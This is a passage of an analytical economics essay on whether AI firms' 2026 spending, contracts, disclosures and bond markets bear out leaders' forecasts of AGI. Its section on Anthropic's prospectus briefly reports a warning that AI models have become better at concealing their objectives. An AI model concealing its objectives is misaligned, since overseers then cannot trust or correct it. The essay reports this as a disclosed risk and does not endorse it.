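Alphabet is raising money even though it has room to borrow. It had its first quarter of negative cash flow since it listed in 2004 and announced plans to issue $85 billion of shares, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian news report on S&P's August assessment. Microsoft could take on debt and similar obligations equal to only about one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) before endangering its top credit rating. If it lost that rating, it could still borrow a great deal at a slightly higher cost.

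Oracle is in a much weaker position. S&P cut its credit rating in July over its AI spending and "an uncertain path to profitability" (Jones 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk. One more cut would lower about $117 billion of its bonds to junk, and many funds that may hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell them.

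Jones reported that by October the debt of smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave had also sunk to increasingly stressed prices, because investors thought the companies were borrowing too aggressively. Other deals had already shrunk or become more expensive. Nvidia replaced its proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI with $30 billion, OpenAI's autumn share sale raised half the minimum it had sought, and SoftBank had to guarantee a loan that it first tried to secure with its OpenAI shares alone.

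Yet lenders and investors have supplied far more than analysts thought the companies would need. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $632 billion in 2029. They passed that level in 2026. In January 2026, Moody's expected the five and CoreWeave to invest about $500 billion in data centers that year (Insurance Journal, 2026), and by December it expected $800 billion. The two figures may not cover the same spending, but most of these companies clearly had not reached a fixed financial limit at the start of the year.

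### Does investment jump when cash arrives?

Economists' standard test for whether a company is short of money is to check whether it invests more when it gets more cash. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988), Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen argued that this should happen if the company can't borrow freely. If it can, its investment should depend on its opportunities instead.

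"Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment," a 1988 paper by Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen, studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They used stock market values to account for differences in investment opportunities, and they expected companies that paid almost no dividends to be short of money. In that group, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents of extra investment, compared with about 23 cents among companies that paid the most generous dividends.

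In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales read the annual reports of 49 companies that paid almost no dividends. In about 85 percent of company-years, they found no sign that the company lacked the money to invest more. The companies with the easiest access to money also had the strongest link between cash and investment. One reason may be that when customers buy more, a company often has both more money and a better reason to expand.

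Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that Kaplan and Zingales had classed companies in financial distress as the most constrained. Such a company may have to pay its creditors with new cash, so its investment hardly rises even though it is very short of money.

Anthropic's results for the two quarters around its $65 billion funding round in late May show why the test is hard to apply:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
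|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute cost | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | $122 billion | $131.9 billion |

Customer demand explains Anthropic's spending and commitments better than new cash does. Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute after the round, but it also took in $5.4 billion more in revenue, and its cash reserves grew. It had already signed contracts with Google and Amazon before the round, when revenue was rising sharply, though the large contracts it signed with SpaceX between May and October are consistent with its having been short of money. By early November, before its stock market listing brought in more cash, it had disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments.

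A company with a large cash balance may still be unable to spend more safely. *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash* (Almeida, Campello and Weisbach, 2004) found that companies with poor access to finance tend to save part of any extra cash flow, while companies with good access show no such pattern. Anthropic may be holding cash because it fears that investors will provide less money when its larger bills come due. But its reserves grew by $10 billion in the third quarter even as it used $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute, so a lack of cash did not keep it from buying more that summer.

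OpenAI fits the test better. It completed a $122 billion funding round in March, and in July it forecast $856 billion of compute and infrastructure spending by 2030, up from its February target of $600 billion. But it had also raised its revenue forecast, so Kaplan and Zingales's objection applies here too. The disappointing share sale in the autumn is more direct evidence that OpenAI could not raise as much as it wanted on the terms it wanted.

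A cleaner test would use a change in a company's cash that has nothing to do with AI. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), Owen Lamont used the 1986 collapse in oil prices. He found that oil companies also cut investment in their unrelated businesses, which suggests that they relied on oil profits to pay for it. Meta's $18 billion settlement and possible $25 billion penalty could provide a similar test, because they don't change what AI is worth. In October, Meta still expected to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, and it planned to sell shares to help finance its AI investments. So far, it has looked for more money instead of cutting its AI budget, although it hasn't exhausted its appeal against the larger penalty.

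### Chips, electricity and construction

Even a company with unlimited money could not have bought all the compute it wanted in 2026. For example, every AI server needs memory chips, and a new memory plant often takes three to five years to build and bring up to full production. Deloitte therefore doesn't expect much new supply in the next year or two, even though it expects the three largest memory makers to increase their capital spending by nearly 340 percent between 2024 and 2027.

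S&P Global reports that investors also see electricity supply, grid access and construction time as possible bottlenecks for data centers. A utility may have to build new lines or power plants before it can connect a large site. Moody's has found that tenants are increasingly willing to share the cost of construction problems if that speeds up completion, according to Construction Dive.

Local opposition can stop a project that has money, chips and a power supply. Epoch AI named it as one of the obstacles to finishing Stargate by 2029. A developer can look for another town but will probably have to start again on permits and a grid connection.

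These delays had begun to affect budgets by October, when Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. According to Monitor Daily, S&P already thought in November 2025 that a lack of capacity, not of demand, was limiting the hyperscalers' growth. S&P also found that managers were more afraid of investing too little than of building too much.

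### How a shortage raises spending without adding compute

When supply cannot grow quickly, companies that try to buy more mostly push up the price. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM, the main working memory in servers, rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025. TrendForce expected them to rise about another 270 percent in 2026. A chip that cost $100 in mid-2025 would then cost about $600 at the end of 2026.

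TrendForce gives three reasons for its forecast that the nine largest cloud companies will spend 60 percent more in 2027, according to EconoTimes:

1. Complete server systems are getting more expensive. Revenue from AI servers should rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion while shipments grow by almost 36 percent, so the average price would rise by about 41 percent.
2. Shortages are making components, especially memory, more expensive.
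3. Some suppliers want payment in advance, so companies are spending money now on equipment they will receive later.

Only part of the rise in server prices is inflation, because newer servers contain more chips. IDC expects revenue from servers of all kinds to grow by 54 percent in 2026 and shipments by about 12 percent. It attributes most of the revenue growth to better-equipped servers and higher component costs.

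In August TrendForce expected the nine companies' capital spending to grow by 50 percent in 2027, and memory's share of it to rise from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, with memory rising from $47 to $102 and everything else falling from $53 to $48. Memory would therefore take more than the whole increase, although TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, to grow by only 27 percent.

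The 68 percent is hard to believe. It would mean these companies spend about $1 trillion on memory in 2027, based on TrendForce's October forecast of $1.5 trillion in total spending. TrendForce expects worldwide server sales that year to total only about $1.1 trillion, and that includes the servers' expensive processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the share lower, at about 30 percent for 2026, up from 8 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Today. SemiAnalysis also expects DRAM prices to more than double in 2026.

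If memory is 30 percent of spending and its price has doubled, about 15 percent of the 2026 total pays for higher prices. Microsoft reported a similar share. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) attributed about $25 billion, or 13 percent, of the company's $190 billion spending outlook in May to rising component costs. With TrendForce's memory share and price increases, the share paying for higher prices could be as high as a third. The nine companies' spending is on course to grow by 106 percent in 2026. Excluding the increase in memory prices, growth would be about 75 percent on SemiAnalysis's numbers and 36 percent on TrendForce's.

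A shortage therefore explains why the companies haven't added more gigawatts better than it explains why they haven't spent more dollars. One company can usually get more chips by outbidding another, and if all of them had become more confident about AGI, they would have bid prices even higher. Money matters less where suppliers don't sell to the highest bidder. Some memory contracts signed since spring 2026 have price ceilings, and utilities often connect customers in the order they applied. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

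### Who was short of what?

By late 2026, different companies faced different limits:

| Company | Main limit | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and CoreWeave | Money | Bonds priced as risky debt |
| SoftBank | Money | Lenders wanted a corporate guarantee |
| OpenAI | Money, and unfinished data centers | Autumn share sale raised half the minimum sought |
| Anthropic | Capacity | Paid a premium for short-term compute while its cash grew |
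| Microsoft | Capacity | Cut its forecast because deliveries were late |
| Alphabet | Probably capacity | Ample room to borrow |
| Amazon | Neither yet | Could borrow more, but risks a downgrade |
| Meta | Neither yet | Kept its budget despite large legal costs |
| SpaceX | Not capacity | Kept renting chips to Anthropic after raising $75 billion |

According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Moody's considers the leading Chinese companies more financially constrained than their American peers because their main businesses are smaller and less profitable. Moody's expects them to spend about $140 billion in 2026, less than a fifth of the American total.

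The American hyperscalers could borrow more, but far less than they would need to act on Amodei's odds. To own $7.5 trillion of equipment by the end of 2027, they would need about $5.8 trillion more than their budgets imply. If lenders let their debt rise from $770 billion to twice their yearly cash flow of $644 billion, they could borrow about $520 billion more, or 9 percent of what they would need. S&P would let Oracle's debt reach 4.5 times its EBITDA before another downgrade. If all the hyperscalers borrowed up to the same multiple, with cash flow as a rough stand-in for EBITDA, they could raise about $2.1 trillion, or a little over a third of what they would need. Their $1 trillion of leases would use up much of that borrowing capacity once the leases began.

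The companies could also sell shares. If Meta issued new shares worth 10 percent of its $1.6 trillion market value, it would raise about $160 billion, more than its capital spending for 2026. Moody's measured the $644 billion after dividends, so some of these companies were still paying out cash they could have invested. A company that expected each dollar of AI investment to return several dollars would have a strong reason to stop paying dividends.

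Even if the companies could raise $5.8 trillion, physical limits would stop them from spending it. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that sum would buy about 140 gigawatts of data centers, roughly nine times what the industry built in 2026. Limits on funding and supply together therefore explain most of the gap between actual spending and what Amodei's odds would justify by the end of 2027.

Shortages of memory and power explain less about spending in later years, because memory plants funded today could open between 2029 and 2031, and utilities would have time to build new power lines. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have $2.8 trillion of spending commitments, some of which run for decades. Building the 300 gigawatts that Amodei expected in 2029 would cost about $12 trillion in that year alone. Lenders would not finance all of the difference, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could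 have committed hundreds of billions of dollars more if they had been as confident as Amodei was.

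## Are the claims inflated to attract money, staff and attention?

Amodei, Altman and Musk may be less confident than they sound. A leader may exaggerate knowingly, or may believe a forecast that is too high. Investors can lose money either way, but only knowing exaggeration would explain why a company spends less than its own forecast justifies.

### When talk carries information

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes what is now called cheap talk, meaning claims that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that listeners cannot check. Suppose AGI would be worth between zero and $10 trillion to a company, and investors think every value in that range is equally likely. The company's leader knows the true value but wants investors to act as if it were $1 trillion higher.

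Investors know about this motive and discount the leader's claims. In the model, the leader can then tell them only whether the value is above or below $3 trillion. Investors act as if the prize were worth $6.5 trillion, the middle of the upper range, when the leader claims a large value, and $1.5 trillion when the leader claims a small one. A leader whose prize is worth exactly $3 trillion wants them to act as if it were worth $4 trillion. That is halfway between $1.5 trillion and $6.5 trillion, so this leader has no reason to prefer either claim. Investors couldn't trust a more precise claim, because a leader with a $5 trillion prize would say $6 trillion. If the leader wanted investors to overestimate the prize by $2.5 trillion or more, investors would learn nothing from the leader's claims.

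The model assumes that AI leaders know what AGI is worth, and none of them does. But they gain from making large forecasts. Investors pay more for shares when forecasts are high, and Fortune (2026) described the competition for existing Anthropic shares as "rabid". Recruits take part of their pay in shares, so a high forecast makes a job offer look better. Suppliers build for customers they expect to grow, and OpenAI prepared its $856 billion spending forecast for a computing deal.

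Regulators may react differently, because a huge payoff is an argument for government control as well as for quick building permits. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a public claim can be more credible than a private one if different listeners would reward lies in opposite directions. Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI would eliminate half of all white-collar jobs within five years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*). That prediction may excite investors, but it also alarms voters, so it is a little more credible than one he gave only to investors.

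### What the law does to forecasts

Claims are more informative when the speaker pays for getting them wrong, and American securities law makes some forecasts riskier than others. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, which Congress added in 1995, limits private lawsuits over projections of revenue, spending plans and similar statements. It covers companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An investor who sues such a company over a forecast loses if any one of these is true:

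- The company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision.
- The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

On an earnings call, an executive can meet the first condition by warning that results may differ and referring listeners to a written list of risks. This law also doesn't require companies to update old forecasts. Meta and Amazon therefore take little legal risk when they predict a great future for AI.

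The safe harbor excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also excludes companies that don't yet report to the SEC, such as OpenAI. According to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), private companies can still rely on an older court doctrine, "bespeaks caution", which protects forecasts that come with sufficient warnings.

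Companies face more legal risk for what they put in an IPO prospectus than for other public statements, because investors can sue over a false statement there without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still mislead investors by omitting facts that undermine the opinion.

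Most companies respond to the IPO exclusion by leaving forecasts out. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that the exclusion has the effect of "silencing nearly all public disclosure of management projections". When Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June 2026, its notice gave only basic facts about the planned sale.

The absence of a forecast from a prospectus is weak evidence that the company doesn't believe it. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have removed a prediction of trillions in revenue whether or not Amodei believed it. The claims that stayed in are more informative, but only if they are specific enough to be false. Courts generally dismiss lawsuits over vague praise, or "puffery", so a company can promise an "age of miracles" even in a prospectus with almost no legal risk.

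### Anthropic's speeches and its prospectus

Anthropic did promise an "age of miracles", as Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, reported. The table compares other passages from the prospectus with what Amodei has said elsewhere:

| Subject | Amodei's essays and interviews | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Hard to see how there would not be trillions in revenue before 2030 | AI's spread is "one of the largest opportunities in history" |
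| Timing | Powerful AI possible within one to two years | AI may "imminently" speed up progress dramatically |
| Growth | Revenue rising tenfold a year | "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time" |
| Jobs | AI replaces software engineers' work within a year | Claude models write "a large and growing share of our code" |
| Danger | 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

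The claim about opportunity in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* has no date or dollar figure. Anthropic predicted in a September draft that AI would transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). This claim is bolder but would be just as hard to disprove in court. Neither passage does much to test Amodei's forecast of trillions.

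The warning about growth that Kahn reported is compatible with that forecast. Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2029 if it multiplied by about two and a half each year from its third-quarter level of $68 billion a year. That would be much slower growth than the past year's twelvefold increase.

The prospectus makes claims about technology that are nearly as bold as those in the speeches. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor could test that claim against internal documents. Few companies would build their prospectus around a plan they considered fantasy, so this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic takes rapid progress seriously.

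The evidence on jobs is weaker. In the same document, Anthropic warned that it might fail to hire, train and keep enough salespeople, and Garfinkle found that the company spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026. A company that expected AI to take over most office work very soon might worry less about recruiting. But lawyers put such warnings in almost every prospectus, and sales work may be slower to automate than programming.

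In its IPO filing, Anthropic was more restrained about danger than Amodei has been. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported both his odds and the warning in the table. She counted about 94 pages on risks of all kinds in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. Yet Mowshowitz thought the company played down the danger and treated problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing included little about risks to anyone other than investors.

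Anthropic was restrained in its warnings of extinction when it was asking the public for money, which suggests that it expected them to put investors off. Some critics dismiss such warnings as advertising for a powerful product, but if they worked well as advertising, Anthropic would have had a reason to emphasize them then.

In September, Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, predicted that Anthropic would feed reporters stories of profitability based on undefined accounting but never make the claim in writing. Anthropic did make the claim in its prospectus in October. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report that the company disclosed a $1.6 billion operating profit for the first half of 2026 by its own adjusted measure, and a $693 million operating loss by standard accounting. Readers who had heard only that Anthropic was profitable would not have known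 about the loss.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

The IPO exclusion also applied to SpaceX's June listing, so if its prospectus left out Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by 2027, that would be equally weak evidence that he doubts the prediction. A contract that SpaceX disclosed is more useful evidence. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute when SpaceX filed for its IPO. The payments are now due to reach $3.1 billion a month, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

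The rental runs until 2029, but the notice period would let Musk take the chips back within three months if he thought a breakthrough was near. The rental is therefore weaker evidence that he expects AGI late than the end date alone would be. He would still lose the use of the chips for research until he got them back.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Altman's statements. Its audited accounts for 2025 came out through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The accounts confirmed the $13 billion revenue figure that Altman had disputed and showed that OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on its operations and $60.4 billion overall.

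### Have insiders sold their shares?

Employees and founders can back their forecasts with their own money by keeping their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI would have let them sell more than $10 billion. After adjusting for the new shares OpenAI has issued since, the shares they sold would have been worth roughly twice as much by November 2026.

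Existing shareholders sold only about $1.9 billion of shares in Anthropic's listing, or about 0.2 percent of the company's $965 billion valuation in May. Banks usually require insiders to keep most of their shares for several months after a listing, so many shareholders may have kept theirs because they had to rather than out of confidence.

Selling shares would not prove that an employee doubts the company's forecasts either. Suppose an employee has $10 million, including $9.5 million in company shares, and thinks the shares have a 60 percent chance of tripling and a 40 percent chance of becoming worthless. That is an average expected gain of 80 percent, but under the Kelly criterion the employee should keep only 40 percent of their wealth in the shares, which means selling $5.5 million of them. Keeping all $9.5 million would meet the criterion only if the employee thought the shares had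 about a 97 percent chance of tripling.

People also sell shares to pay taxes, buy houses or give money away. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, so one of them could sell a large stake to fund donations, whatever they believed about AGI. It would be stronger evidence that insiders doubted their forecasts if most of them sold nearly all the shares they could, well beyond what diversification required, while publicly predicting enormous gains.

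Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. This control is weak evidence of what they believe. People who expected to build a country of geniuses would care a great deal about keeping control, but Zuckerberg kept control of Meta long before he talked about superintelligence.

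### Evidence that leaders mean it

Some AI leaders made similar claims before they had much to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AI. DeepMind was then a small company, three years away from being bought by Google. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch as a nonprofit, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Both men may have hoped to attract backers, but neither had a product whose sales depended on the claim.

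Anthropic has also lost business over its views. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections.

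This is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for some of its principles, and it makes cynical exaggeration less likely. It is weaker evidence that the company believes its forecasts of AGI's value, because a company could refuse to build autonomous weapons simply because it thinks today's models make too many mistakes.

Employees have less reason than the chief executive to exaggerate in a survey. In *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published on October 16, 2026, 91 percent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Anthropic stood to benefit from the publicity ten days before its prospectus, but it could hardly have persuaded nearly all of its respondents to pretend, so the belief is probably widespread inside the company.

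That doesn't make the belief accurate, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company and stay there. If they were about 16 times as likely as other people to work at Anthropic and answer its survey, that alone would explain the gap between the public's 39 percent and the staff's 91 percent. That is a large multiple, but Anthropic recruits from a small group of people with strong views about AI. Staff may also know about unreleased models, although the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

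Competition similarly favors optimistic leaders. If a dozen founders make honest but mistaken estimates of AGI's value, the one with the highest estimate will tend to raise the most money and build the largest company. The public will then hear mostly from the most optimistic founders.

### Which forecasts were too high, and which too low?

If leaders routinely inflated their forecasts, most of their mistakes should be in the same direction. The record is more mixed:

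| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any human, probably in 2025 | By January 2026 he expected it in 2026 or 2027 | Too early |
| Stargate partners, January 2025: $100 billion deployed immediately | Reportedly no contracts by mid-2025 | Too high |
| Nvidia, September 2025: up to $100 billion for OpenAI | $30 billion agreed in February 2026 | Too high |
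| Anthropic, 2025: revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028 | Third-quarter revenue in 2026 was already equivalent to about $68 billion a year | Probably too low |
| Amodei, December 2025: revenue of $20 billion to $50 billion in 2026 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months | Probably too low |

If Anthropic's revenue stayed level in the fourth quarter, it would reach about $50 billion for the year, the top of Amodei's range. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic*, a partly machine-written profile, gives the company's target in February 2026 as $20 billion to $26 billion, which its revenue passed by the end of September. Outside analysts made similar underestimates. In 2026, for example, hyperscalers passed the level of spending that Bank of America had forecast for 2029.

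The forecasts that were too low were mostly about a company's ordinary revenue and spending, while those that were too high or too early were about new technology and announced deals. The difference could arise because people exaggerate more when being wrong would do them little harm. Anthropic used its revenue forecasts to decide how much compute to reserve, so overestimating could have bankrupted it, whereas Musk loses little when he misses another predicted date.

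Companies also have an obvious reason to exaggerate their revenue forecasts, since investors use them to value shares. Anthropic's forecasts were too low, which is evidence that its leaders don't inflate everything. But companies sometimes set low targets so that they can beat them, and 2026 was an exceptional year for a company that was already doing well. A few forecasts from Anthropic are also not enough to conclude that the whole industry is modest about revenue.

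### Which claims look inflated?

Round-number spending plans are the most suspect. Leaders announce them to win over governments and business partners, and can usually abandon them with little consequence. Zuckerberg gave his $600 billion figure without being sure which number Trump wanted, though Meta has since kept roughly to that pace.

The predicted dates look too optimistic, but they show less sign of deceit. Musk's prediction for 2025 was wrong, and his renting out chips raises some doubt about how firmly he believes the new date. Amodei's dates have not all passed. The prospectus and staff survey from his company, Anthropic, suggest that people there share his expectation of rapid progress, though they may be wrong because optimists chose to work there.

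The size of the payoff is the hardest claim to judge because nobody can yet check a forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030. Anthropic's growth in 2026 made that forecast look more plausible than it did in February. The most likely exaggeration is about who would receive the revenue. An investor who assumed that Anthropic would receive all the trillions Amodei forecasts could overvalue the company several times over, even if his forecast came true.

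Inflated announcements can explain why OpenAI had binding contracts for only about half of the $1.4 trillion that Altman called commitments. But they don't explain Anthropic's caution in early 2026 well, because Amodei had publicly argued against buying as much compute as his boldest forecast implied, and his revenue forecast for the year was too low.

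## Do contracts and market prices suggest that the payoff is thought to be distant?

AI leaders may believe in their technology but privately expect its payoff later than their public forecasts suggest. Patel raised this possibility when he told Amodei that Anthropic's caution was compatible with expecting trillions in about ten years. Outsiders can't check these private expectations, but they can examine contract dates, the rough schedule on which chips lose value, and the prices set by investors, who lose money if they misjudge the timing.

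### Three delays

A payoff can be distant in three ways:

- **Capability delay:** the time until AI can do the work.
- **Revenue delay:** the further time until customers pay for it, which is the diffusion lag that Amodei described.
- **Profit delay:** the further time until a company earns more from the work than it spends on compute, staff and its next model.

Suppose a company expects AGI in 2028, large revenue in 2031 and large profits only in 2036, because rivals keep prices low until then. At a 15 percent discount rate, a business that will be worth $10 trillion in 2036 is worth about $2.5 trillion today. If the large profits began when AGI arrived in 2028, the business would be worth about $7.6 trillion today. The company could therefore sincerely expect AGI in two years and still value the business at only a third of what an outsider would guess from its forecast.

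Anthropic's prospectus gives mixed evidence on how long profits will be delayed. *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that compute costs fell from more than 250 percent of quarterly revenue to 48 percent, which brings profit closer. But revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, partly because OpenAI gained market share and some business customers moved to cheaper open models. If customers can switch that easily, competition could hold prices down for years after the revenue arrives.

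Equipment purchases are mainly evidence of when companies expect revenue, while share prices depend on when investors expect profit. Long-term interest rates might show whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy.

### How long the equipment lasts

Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions about depreciation and returns, a dollar's worth of chips must earn 40 cents in its first year, 30 cents in its second and less each year after that. The table applies the same method to buildings, which lose value more slowly, and assumes that a company buys everything at the start of 2027. The last two columns show the share of the cost that the company recovers in each period, after discounting.

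| | Value lost each year | Recovered by the end of 2031 | Recovered from 2040 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 25% | 88% | 0.4% |
| Buildings and power equipment | 5% | 62% | 8% |

A company that expected no revenue until 2040 should therefore wait until about 2039 to buy its chips. If it invested $100 billion elsewhere at 15 percent a year for the 12 years until then, it would have $535 billion to spend on much better chips. Longer-lasting chips would barely change this. If chips bought now lost only 15 percent of their value each year, the company could still recover only 2 percent of their cost from 2040 on.

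Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data center. The hyperscalers' budgets of more than $1 trillion for 2027 are therefore very hard to explain unless the companies expect to recover most of the money by the early 2030s.

The revenue doesn't have to come from AGI, though. AI customers would need to spend about $840 billion a year to pay for the equipment in place by the end of 2027, and better versions of today's coding tools and assistants might bring in that much. So a company could buy the same chips whether it expected AGI in 2028, in 2045 or never.

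Long leases and power contracts are weaker evidence about when companies expect the payoff. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates up to its 2031 fiscal year. Landlords and power companies often want long contracts because they have to repay their own lenders. The tenant can use the building for any kind of computing or sublet it. Even in a 30-year lease with level rent, the first ten years account for about three-quarters of the present value of the payments at a 15 percent discount rate.

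Half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations fall due before the end of 2030. A company that privately expected its revenue to come in the late 2030s would have tried to arrange small payments now and large ones later.

### Why companies buy in stages

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why a company might delay an investment that already looks profitable. If the company can't undo the investment and will soon know more, waiting lets it invest only if the news is good.

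Suppose a company can build a data center for $10 billion. Demand has an even chance of being strong, which would make the data center worth $20 billion, or weak, which would make it worth $4 billion. The company will know which in a year. If it waits until then to start, the data center will open late and be worth $3 billion less if demand is strong. Or the company could spend $1 billion now on land and a grid connection, pay the other $9 billion only if demand turns out to be strong, and open on time.

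| Choice | Average profit, ignoring interest |
|---|---|
| Build everything now | $2 billion |
| Wait a year | $3.5 billion |
| Secure the site now and decide in a year | $4.5 billion |

Waiting would be better than building everything now unless opening late cost more than $6 billion. That could happen if a rival took the customers and kept them.

Buying in stages is therefore a sign that a company is uncertain and expects to learn something useful soon, not that the payoff is far away. A company that was sure nothing would happen before 2040 would have no reason to pay now for a site it could use in 2028.

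Several AI contracts let the customer leave early. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion under their contract, but it can leave with 90 days' notice, so it is bound to pay at most about $9 billion at any one time. Meta can leave its joint-venture campus in 2033, so it presumably expects to know by then whether it needs the space.

The terms also reflect what the other side wants, and SpaceX may have asked for the notice period. But about 76 percent of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in disclosed commitments had no termination rights or conditions, which suggests the company was fairly confident it would need the capacity.

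### Would people save if they expected explosive growth?

Bond prices can indicate what investors expect of the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. They developed the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

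People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief makes people less willing to lend, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates.

Economists write this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die. σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be 31 percent.

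The actual rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply for decades. They supported the theory with data from four countries, in which higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. For the risk of extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

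The argument is much less dramatic when investors are uncertain. Suppose explosive growth or extinction would make money repaid in 30 years almost worthless to the lender, and that the chance of this is p. A 30-year bond is then worth only 1 − p times as much, so its yearly return must rise by about −ln(1 − p)/30:

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
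| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 10 points |

By May 2026 the rate had risen to 2.7 percent, according to Wachter and Wachter. If AI alone caused the 1.1-point rise, it would correspond to about a 28 percent chance. But government borrowing and many other things also affect interest rates, so 28 percent is closer to an upper limit in this simple model. Amodei puts the chance of AI equivalent to a country of geniuses within ten years at 95 percent or more. Bond investors evidently don't share his confidence, or don't think such AI would lead to explosive growth or extinction. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing on a Mercatus Center podcast (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

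### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

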